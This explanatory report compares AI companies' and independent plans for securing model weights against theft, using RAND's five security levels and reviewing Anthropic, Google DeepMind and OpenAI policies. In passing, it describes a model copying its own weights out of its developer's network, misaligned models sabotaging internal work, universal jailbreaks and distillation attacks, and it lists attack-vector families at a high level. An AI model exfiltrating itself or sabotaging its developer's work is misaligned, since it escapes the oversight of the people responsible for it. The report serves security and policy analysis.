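# Protecting AI models from state-level theft: developers' plans and independent plans compared

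## Model weights, attackers and the five security levels

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They encode nearly everything the model can do, and for the largest models they take up terabytes of storage. Anyone who copies them can run and modify the model without the developer's permission, so the weights of a leading model are a target for attackers ranging from amateur hackers to foreign governments.

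Proposals for reaching very advanced AI safely differ on how well a developer must guard its model weights. Plans by people outside the AI companies commonly require that a developer can withstand theft by nation states before its systems automate AI research. In their own plans, the companies commit to less, or make that standard depend on what competitors and governments do. Comparing the two groups of plans requires a common scale of attackers and defences. The usual one comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, sorted attackers into five classes and defined a security level for each, SL1 to SL5.

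### What a thief gains

Training a leading model takes large amounts of computing power, data and unpublished methods, and anyone who wants to rebuild one has to assemble them all again. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with a copy of the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is the structure into which the weights fit, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). These figures are for 2023 models, but whatever the exact sums, a thief pays for a break-in and some storage instead of a training run.

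The thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. A company that serves its model over the internet can log queries, block dangerous ones and close accounts, but it can't do any of this when a copy runs on someone else's machines. Other safeguards are built into the weights, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an adversary with the weights could remove those safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares stolen weights with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It adds that a stolen model might come without any safeguards, presumably because nobody prepared it for release.

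The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Four harms that need different defences

A thief who steals weights gets a finished model, while one who steals algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished training methods and research findings, gets a better way to build models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2024 report, argues that some of these secrets are more valuable than any single model because a good method can be reused in every later generation. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments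 of its answers. A thief with the technique before its publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards. They would still have needed their own chips, data and engineers, which a thief of weights mostly does not.

Such secrets are also harder to protect. They are in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some are short enough to reveal in a casual conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore give them five security levels of their own, in addition to those for weights. A developer could reach SL4 for its weights but remain far below that for its methods, which is a problem for any plan that protects only the weights.

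An intruder can also tamper with a model without stealing it, by altering the weights or the training data so that the model behaves as the intruder wishes. RAND puts tampering outside its scope. This matters to anyone who borrows RAND's security levels, because several of the stronger protections against theft limit how much data can leave the building, and a saboteur does not need to take anything out.

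The fourth harm involves no human thief. A model running inside the developer's network could copy its own weights to computers elsewhere. RAND describes its attacker classes by people, time and money, and such a model fits none of them well because it would start with something like an insider's access and no budget. Some defences against human thieves, such as a hardware cap on outgoing data, would also apply to the model, but others, such as background checks on staff, would not.

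### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six information security specialists in national security agencies. It first sorted attackers into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5. Each class includes all the abilities of the classes below it, and each has a security level with the same number.

| Level and class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Example attacker |
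|---|---|---|---|
| SL1, OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| SL2, OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone |
| SL3, OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | A well-known criminal hacking group |
| SL4, OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, one year | Up to $10 million | A foreign intelligence agency on a standard operation |
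| SL5, OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | A leading cyber power on one of its few top-priority operations |

The dollar figures understate what the two state classes can do because they cover only the specific operation. A state already has a stockpile of software flaws to exploit, access to telephone and internet infrastructure, and legal protection for its people. RAND points out that estimates of the cost of breaking into a system are therefore misleading, since the state paid most of that cost years ago and can reuse the same tools.

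### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND then listed 38 attack vectors in nine families, each vector a separate technique that brings an attacker closer to the weights. A technique was included if RAND found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that are not public.

| Family | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
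| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Spyware on the iPhones of staff at Kaspersky, itself a security company |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Lapsus$, a loose group with teenage members, which got into Microsoft, Nvidia and Okta |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | The secret ownership of Crypto AG, a maker of encryption devices, by American and German intelligence |
| Bypassing the security system altogether | 3 | An access token with excessive permissions that exposed 38 terabytes of Microsoft's data |
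| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Researchers' extraction of part of the weights of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Seventeen malware frameworks that used USB devices to reach isolated networks |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | A $180 USB cable that gives remote control of a device |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | A backdoor in xz, a widely used open-source compression tool |
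| Human intelligence | 5 | Ana Montes, an American official who spied for Cuba |

One AI-specific attack vector is distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. The attacker doesn't need to break in and never obtains the original weights.

Strong defences against one family of attacks do not make up for weak defences against another. Excellent software defences are no help if a researcher has left a forgotten copy of the weights on a neglected server. Eight of the 38 vectors separate states from other attackers, because they are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but within reach of OC4 or OC5. A company that has prepared only for criminals may not have considered them. Attackers also differ in how many zero-days (software flaws unknown to the vendor) they hold, and RAND observes that defending against an attacker with two is a different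 problem from defending against one with fifty.

### What "likely" means

With the experts' help, RAND then scored every attack vector for every class of attacker from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). The score estimates how likely a single operation using that vector is to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 defences. Success means real progress towards the weights, which may fall well short of obtaining them. RAND assigned each protective measure to the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 on the vector that the measure blocks. The experts then adjusted the resulting lists over several rounds.

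The levels are defined more loosely, without numerical probabilities. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, or most of that class's operations. The wording for SL5 is even weaker, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations".

This vagueness matters because attackers can try repeatedly. Suppose each operation of a given class has a 95% chance of failing against a developer. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds would be 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. Real attempts on one target are not independent, because they face the same defences, so this figure is only illustrative. Still, a developer could meet the definition of a level in good faith and lose its weights within a few years to attackers of the class it had prepared for.

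### From SL1 to SL5

For each level, RAND also drew up a benchmark, a list of the measures it estimates are the minimum needed to reach that level. The level itself is defined by the outcome, which is that a given class of attacker will probably fail. Because the benchmark is only an estimate, a company can implement every measure on the SL3 list and still not be secure against OC3.

SL1 is ordinary commercial practice: encryption, access logs and a second factor at login. SL2 applies the same kinds of measures without gaps, keeps the weights on servers rather than laptops, and brings in outside reviewers. It doesn't cover insiders, even though they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 does cover them, and the defender has to assume that the attacker already has some access. Fewer people may therefore reach the weights, and those who do work through software that makes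 copying hard. Insiders and crime syndicates are in the same class because robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

SL4 rules out relying on software and general-purpose hardware at critical points, and SL5 requires all weights outside production use to be kept on a completely isolated network. The benchmarks call for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Others have since taken up SL5 as a target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) cites American government rules for rooms that hold classified material.

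The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper levels are best read as a rough midpoint of informed opinion, and a plan that requires SL5 relies on measures that nobody has shown to be sufficient.

### Two meanings of "state-level theft"

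A promise to protect weights "against nation states" can refer to either SL4 or SL5. SL4 covers a state's routine cyber operations. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations of that size in a year; RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. SL5 covers the few operations that a leading state prioritizes most, which have ten times as many people and a hundred times as much money as the routine ones.

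A developer at SL4 should therefore expect to lose its weights to a top-priority effort. SL4 is not defined as protecting against such an effort, and RAND added the SL5 measures because it judged the SL4 ones too weak for that attacker. The experts who considered SL3 sufficient would disagree, but a plan based on their view would rely on one end of a wide range of expert opinion.

Which meaning of "state-level" matters depends on how badly a state wants the model, which probably changes as models improve. A chatbot somewhat better than the free alternatives may not be worth a billion dollars and several years of a thousand specialists' time, but a system that could do the work of a whole AI research staff plausibly is. So the closer a plan's security deadline is to the arrival of such a system, the less adequate it is to read "state-level" as SL4.

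Both readings leave out the developer's own government. Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign state that steals in secret. RAND expects defence to be significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic organisations.

### Two groups of plans and three questions

RAND's levels describe what protection requires, but not which models need it. Developer plans and independent plans both try to answer that question. A developer plan, written by an AI company or by its staff, sets out how the company will reach advanced AI safely. An independent plan is a proposal on the same subject by people who do not work for an AI developer. The plans use different vocabularies and few of their statements can be compared directly, so this report uses the same three questions to compare them.

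Plans are easiest to compare when each uses RAND's levels to specify which attacker it is designed to stop. Phrases like "sophisticated actors" have to be translated into a level, and sometimes the text doesn't make clear whether they mean SL3, SL4 or SL5.

Two capability points matter most in deciding when protection must be in place. One is automated AI research, when AI systems do most or all of the work of a developer's researchers and engineers. The other is transformative AI, which can replace top human researchers or change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. If protection is late for the point it was meant for, the model weights may already have been stolen.

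Plans also differ in how binding they are. A plan may require the developer to stop work until the protection exists, state the protection as an aim, or recommend that the industry as a whole reach it. It may also bind the developer only while competitors do the same, and a high security level with that condition can commit the company to less than a lower level without conditions.

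## What Anthropic has promised about state-level theft

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first developer plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy ties security and other safeguards to what a model can do, and Anthropic had issued nine versions of it by July 2026. The 2025 versions required the company to have protection against theft by states before it trained or deployed a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. Since February 2026, Anthropic has recommended that protection for the industry as a whole and no longer commits to providing it alone.

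### The requirement up to version 2.1

Anthropic described the original policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The policy sorted both models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). These are Anthropic's own levels, and ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3.

From Version 2.0 (October 2024) onward, an ASL was only a set of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined which set a model needed. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic also clarified which attackers the ASL-3 Security Standard was and was not meant to stop. It withdrew a commitment to protect models at the lower ASL-2 against distillation, on the grounds that none of them had reached a dangerous capability. A model's ability to replicate itself autonomously, which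 had automatically triggered stronger safeguards, now led to more testing and faster preparation of those safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that significantly advance AI development.

Version 2.1, of March 2025, split that threshold in two, according to Anthropic's policy page. A model reaches the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, when it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and it then needs ASL-3 security. It reaches the higher one, AI R&D-5, when it can dramatically accelerate effective scaling, meaning the combined effect of growing computing power and better algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires at least ASL-4 security for AI R&D-5, and perhaps a higher standard. ASL-4 security is meant to stop "state-level adversaries" from stealing the weights. Anthropic also expected to need ASL-4 security for models that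 could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

Anthropic never wrote down the measures ASL-4 would require. It planned to add them in an update but replaced the whole scheme first. Its remark that AI R&D-5 might need more than ASL-4 suggests that ASL-4 was closer to SL4 than to SL5.

Anthropic was more specific about what it would do if it failed to meet the requirement, at least for ASL-3. If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic could provide neither that nor an equivalent stopgap, it would delete the model's weights and pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place. Anthropic considered the safeguards achievable "with sufficient investment and advance planning".

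### The insiders that version 2.2 excluded

ASL-3 was the standard Anthropic had to prepare for as its models improved, so its scope mattered more in practice than that of the unwritten ASL-4. It covers politically motivated hackers, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that attack widely without choosing a particular target. It does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or roughly ten non-state groups that have state-like resources and can build new attacks on zero-days. Anthropic excluded these attackers on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do, which has no bearing on whether Anthropic could keep them out.

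In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote about insiders. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard. Version 2.2 excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as one who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An engineer with no espionage skills therefore counts as sophisticated if they are allowed to request access. The standard now covers only insiders who would first have to get past the access controls.

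Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave a reason for each of the two capabilities that required ASL-3. The first is helping people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and Anthropic thinks they are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a prompt that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. The few employees who could steal the model would add little to that risk. The second is AI R&D-4, where Anthropic's concern is that a model could sabotage work inside the company, which requires no theft.

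Both arguments cover only part of the change they support. A thief who publishes the weights gives everyone a model without safeguards, and the developer can't patch a published copy the way it can patch a jailbreak. If a model can do an entry-level researcher's job, a rival with a stolen copy can use it to speed up its own research. Theft at AI R&D-4 can therefore do harm even if the model never sabotages anything.

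The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with keeping criminal groups in scope, because these groups often get in by taking over an employee's account or device, which gives them whatever access that employee had. A company that isn't protected against the employee seems unlikely to be highly protected against such a group. RAND puts insiders and crime syndicates in the same class, so ASL-3 after version 2.2 requires somewhat less than RAND's SL3.

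Anthropic may still have had good defences against these insiders. In October 2024 it published a non-binding list of controls it planned for ASL-3. Access to weights would be temporary and need more than one person's approval, researchers would get tools that don't expose the weights directly, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders. All of these would hinder employees as well as outsiders. The amendment lowered what Anthropic had to demonstrate to declare ASL-3 met, but it didn't necessarily change what Anthropic built.

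The promise about states was part of ASL-4, so the amendment did not formally change it. But recruiting an employee is one of the more obvious ways for a state to steal the weights, and after May 2025 no standard that Anthropic had written out covered theft by a recruited employee.

### Company plans and industry recommendations

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now separates what it expects to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. It says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because a developer that stops alone may let less careful ones take the lead. Anthropic also dropped fixed lists of controls for future models, which it had come to see as too rigid. Under the new version, a developer should instead make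 a strong argument that its models are safe from certain kinds of attacker.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, dated July 2026, seems to have been the latest when Zinner looked at the company's policy page in November (*Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). The newest entry on the page was a risk report from August. The table compares version 3.4's provisions on theft with the 2025 requirements.

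| What the model can do | Version 2.2 requirement | Version 3.4, Anthropic's own plan | Version 3.4, recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 security | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help expert teams develop new chemical or biological weapons | ASL-4 security expected | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | Roughly SL4 |
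| Do an entry-level AI researcher's work | ASL-3 security | No such threshold | No such threshold |
| Dramatically accelerate AI research | ASL-4 security at minimum | Security research projects and monitoring, with no security level | Roughly SL4 |

The rows match only approximately because Anthropic reworded the thresholds. In version 2.2, the weapons threshold in the second row concerned moderately resourced state programmes. In version 3.4, it concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if such a team can use it in place of a specialist whose skills are shared by perhaps a few hundred people in the world, to develop a weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

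For a model with pandemic-level capabilities, Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. It will also identify the most worrying threat pathways and share recommendations on early detection with policymakers. ASL-3 does not cover states that specifically target the company, so Anthropic's own plan includes no promise to keep the model's weights from a determined state. For the industry, Anthropic recommends stronger security, such that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm with stolen or modified weights. It thinks this would probably take "security roughly in line with RAND SL4".

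Anthropic considers the threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress has doubled in pace, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithms together normally yield a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled rate would be about 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling the pace of progress is a much larger change than doubling each researcher's productivity, because twice the research effort doesn't generally produce twice the progress.

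At that point Anthropic promises to complete ambitious security research projects, which it calls "moonshots", aimed at unprecedented protection against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also promises to keep comprehensive logs of all critical AI development and to have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by humans or models. Anthropic could do all of this and still be unable to stop a state from stealing its models, since the research may show only that the protection is impractical.

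Anthropic's corresponding recommendation to the industry is far more demanding. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that stealing the weights would not make anyone, including teams backed by top-tier states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument must also cover malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Anthropic removed a weaker form of this protection from its own ASL-3 standard in 2025. The recommendation also covers tampering with models, which RAND's levels leave out. The passages on theft refer to model weights, not training methods, so a developer could follow them and still lose its algorithmic secrets.

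Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting the industry standard it recommends for the lowest weapons threshold and for the risk that misaligned models sabotage important work, although it can't guarantee this. It states no such expectation for either of the two thresholds that call for SL4. On automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk, and that it cannot alone guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

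### How firm "roughly SL4" is

Anthropic names SL4, but that level doesn't quite match the outcome it recommends. SL4 doesn't cover the top-priority operations that a model able to automate AI research might attract. If the strong argument has to hold against top-tier states, the appropriate level seems to be SL5.

The recommendation can also weaken, because Anthropic wants security to be calibrated to the strongest plausible attackers "who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". Developers and other actors inside such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. If the United States and China both joined one, a developer in either country could prepare mainly for attackers outside it, perhaps smaller states and criminal groups, and might need less than SL4.

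The exemption makes some sense, because if every participant has to meet the same safety standards, a stolen model is less likely to end up with someone who uses it recklessly. But a state can comply with an agreement on AI safety and still spy for military or commercial advantage. Anthropic also doesn't define what makes a regime credible. No such regime exists yet, so the exemption has no effect for now, and the strongest plausible attackers are still the leading states.

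### Commitments that depend on competitors

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic retains some conditional promises to delay its work. These apply to "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of the industry recommendations. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. On a natural reading, this commitment includes security at around SL4, and it is the closest version 3.4 comes to the old requirement. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic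 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If he is right, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that no competitor is close. Even when it does, the obligation may lapse within months, and the protection could take far longer to build.

Anthropic makes a different promise if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay its own work until it can. One such competitor that can't make these arguments is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. Because the promise compares overall risk, Anthropic could conceivably make up for weaker security with better safeguards elsewhere.

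Last, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any single protection a competitor introduces that is significantly better than its own, if it can do so at similar or lower cost. It will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime. The promise would not apply if, for example, a competitor moved its weights to an isolated network at a cost Anthropic couldn't match.

Anthropic's unconditional commitments are mostly about disclosure. Every three to six months, it must publish a risk report that discusses whether it has crossed the thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets the industry standard for them. If it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other developers' models create the risks anyway, the decision needs explicit approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. If a report covers a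 highly capable model and has significant redactions, an outside reviewer must examine a nearly unredacted version. Anthropic could therefore truthfully report that it has a model that automates AI research and cannot protect it from states, and the policy would not oblige it to stop unless one of the conditional promises also applied.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, approves of the reference to SL4 but calls version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He would have expected Anthropic to try very hard to do at least what it wants everyone to be required to do, and he doesn't think the policy makes that happen. His claim that nothing in it is a commitment is slightly too strong, since the risk reports and the conditional delays are commitments. But his description fits the policy's treatment of state theft, because Anthropic's own plan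 sets no security level to reach and no deadline.

### The dates in the roadmap

Anthropic publishes its dated goals in a separate document, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, and grades itself against them. It may change these goals, but it says it will try not to lower one merely because it has failed to meet it.

In the version of 19 October 2026, the main security goal is "Leveling up across the board". Anthropic has a list of key improvements across many areas of security and aims to achieve "a strong majority" of them by 1 July 2027. It expects these to make it much harder for anyone to compromise its systems to steal the weights or interfere with training. In October it added the physical security of data centres and the security of the underlying computing platform, which matter more as it builds its own data centres. It also aims to have comprehensive logs of its AI development in place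 by 1 January 2027.

In the same document, Anthropic says it is plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". The main security goal could therefore be due several months after Anthropic's systems reach the capability that it thinks calls for SL4. Anthropic expects to have accomplished most of its goals by the time its systems can automate research, but the examples it lists do not include "Leveling up across the board".

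Anthropic may still be protected when the capability arrives. Early 2027 is the early end of the range it finds plausible, not a forecast. The improvements will presumably come into use one at a time, and in May Anthropic expected to make significant progress within a few months. In October it also completed a goal on testing its safeguards against misuse, almost three months early.

A more serious difficulty is that outsiders can't tell how much security the July goal would provide. Anthropic has reasonably redacted parts of the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, but it doesn't say that completing the list would achieve SL4. It could finish every item on time and still be well short of that level. Anthropic also hasn't scheduled its main security work to finish before the earliest date it thinks the capability could arrive. That would have risked a forced pause under the 2025 policy,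 but the current policy permits it.

In May 2026 Anthropic moved the first deadline of its research on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September so that people could work on "Leveling up" instead. Early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks, which RAND's SL5 benchmark depends on, were feasible within the next one or two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". By October it had built a prototype of a more isolated research environment, mainly to measure how much productivity would be lost, but had not focused on physical protection to match.

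### The threshold that Anthropic says it has met

The possibility became less remote in November 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. On 2 November it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for automated AI research. On 10 November it told them it had determined that the threshold was met, according to Zinner, who quotes successive versions of the filing. Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what current models have done. In the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it did not think that model had crossed the threshold, though it was uncertain.

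Outside evidence makes the claim credible but does not settle it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined unpublished data from Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR derived an acceleration factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the Risk Report, where a factor of 2 counts as doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

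The security goal of July 2027 falls almost eight months after Anthropic declared the threshold met. The old requirement would not necessarily have applied in November, because AI R&D-5 was about what a model could do, while the new threshold can be met by an expected change of pace. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's conditional promises apply yet, because they cover highly capable models and Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold without identifying a model that crossed it. A promise triggered by a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop" might already apply, but only if no competitor is close.

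On 30 November, Amodei nevertheless announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and would begin the initial training of its next model in January instead of November. Anthropic is using the time partly to set up new computing systems that protect weights better against theft, Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory.

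The delay is evidence that Anthropic will give up some time for security even when its policy doesn't require it. But six weeks is short for such work, and Anthropic has not publicly tied the end of the delay to SL4 or any other level. WPXI also reports that Amodei wants governments to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Anthropic's policy imposed much the same rule on Anthropic alone until February 2026.

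## What Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI have promised about state-level theft

Google DeepMind and OpenAI also tie security to what their models can do, but neither has unilaterally promised to keep states from stealing its weights. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 once a model can automate AI research, but only as a standard for the whole industry. OpenAI has promised to halt development at a similar point until it has specified stricter controls, but it hasn't named the attackers those controls should stop. This promise was tested in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model to reach the top risk level in its policy.

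### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind's plan is its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Version 3.1, from April, was still the newest in July on the company's web page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*. Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions, and recommends a security level for each. It takes the security levels from RAND, adopting their goals but not RAND's lists of measures. This is sensible, since RAND's lists are only estimates, but it leaves outsiders with no list to check.

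For most dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind recommends its own "Security Level 2+", which builds on SL2 by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The additions may include background checks, teams that look for insider threats, reviews of training data for tampering, and round-the-clock incident response.

Google DeepMind thinks SL2+ is enough for a model that helps people with low to medium resources make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reasons that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be as capable of theft as RAND's OC3, the class of criminal groups and insiders. This reasoning has the same gap as Anthropic's reasoning about insiders, because a more capable thief could pass the weights on to them.

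Google DeepMind reasons differently about cyberattacks. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that could help with them, but it expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage, so it thinks the benefit of higher security probably doesn't justify the harm to innovation. That may be true if defenders have a similar model and know that they need to hurry. But a state that steals the weights in secret can choose when to use the flaws it finds, and defenders may not know that they need to hurry. Google DeepMind has only one critical level for cyber, so even a model as capable as Astra would need no more than SL2+ on cyber grounds.

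Higher levels apply only to models that speed up AI research. Google DeepMind recommends SL3 for a model that has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It recommends no higher level because it expects the acceleration to come from models combined with a developer's workflows, which makes the weights alone less valuable to a thief. They would be worth more to a state that backs a leading AI company than to a criminal group with no research organisation to use them in, but SL3 does not cover theft by states.

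Google DeepMind recommends SL4 when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the cost of the human team. It warns that the result could be catastrophic if an attacker obtained rapidly improving, possibly superhuman AI and nobody had an effective defence. It considers substantial harm to innovation justified only at this threshold. Anthropic's threshold allows for up to five times the cost of its staff. A state might be willing to pay for a system that cost three times as much as the people it replaced, but such a system would cross only Anthropic's threshold.

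Both research thresholds could take effect late. The SL3 threshold is met only after an acceleration has happened, when the weights have already existed for some time. Google DeepMind also formally assesses a new model before its first release outside the company, but a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist. For earlier warning, the company sets "alert thresholds" that should show when a model is approaching a critical level. It may also use evidence of how much AI is accelerating its own research, which it can observe directly.

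### When Google DeepMind accepts less

Google DeepMind can go ahead with a model that crosses one of these thresholds before the recommended protection is in place. It can do so if it judges that the existing security is adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

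The comparison with other developers could cancel the recommendation. Suppose three developers at SL3 each have a model that automates AI research. If all of them had Google DeepMind's policy, each could cite the other two as a reason to stay at SL3, and none would ever reach SL4.

Google DeepMind argues that its recommendations have limited social value unless the entire field applies them. This is largely right when several developers have equally good models. If three developers each have a 50% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 88%. If one developer cuts its risk to 10%, the chance falls only to about 78%, but if all three do, it falls to about 27%. (These figures are invented and assume that the thefts are independent.) The argument is much weaker when one developer is clearly ahead, because a thief can't get an equivalent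 model anywhere else. Anthropic has promised to delay its work in some such cases, while Google DeepMind's rule for accepting risk doesn't distinguish between a leader and one of several equals.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the newsletter Frontier Risk, describes SL2+ as an improvement but notes that the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind says its actual security may commonly exceed the levels it recommends. That is plausible given Google's experience defending large systems, but it isn't a commitment.

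Google DeepMind covers more than RAND does. It includes unauthorised changes to the weights as well as theft, and it expects the same measures to help stop a model from copying itself out, although it acknowledges that RAND did not design its security levels for this purpose. Google DeepMind refers readers to its 2025 paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, for its safeguards against misuse and misaligned models, and to RAND for security levels.

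### OpenAI's High controls and its missing Critical standard

In version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability could significantly increase an existing risk, and a model with "Critical" capability could create a new kind of threat. High models need security controls that OpenAI describes in an appendix. OpenAI had not written controls for Critical models, so it promised to halt further development of any such model until it had.

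The High controls are mostly good general practice. OpenAI limits access to what each job needs, logs and reviews that access, and requires strong authentication. It divides its networks into zones, vets suppliers, watches for intrusions around the clock and brings in outside auditors. More than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure. OpenAI aligns these practices with standards such as ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, and FedRAMP, the American government's programme for approving cloud services.

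OpenAI wants the controls to protect against "external and internal adversaries". This could include foreign intelligence services, because OpenAI neither names states nor excludes them. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the companies' safety practices at AI Lab Watch, thought in 2025 that the controls sounded like SL2 or slightly better. He was judging from general themes, and OpenAI's actual security may have been stronger.

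OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, is a little more specific. It lists encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and approval by several people as protections for unreleased weights. Approval by several people makes it harder for an insider acting alone to take the weights, a kind of theft that SL2 does not try to prevent. But when OpenAI (2026) published the document in May, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

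For AI self-improvement, a model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI gives two signs of this: an AI agent that is better than human research scientists, and a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a pace OpenAI can sustain for several months.

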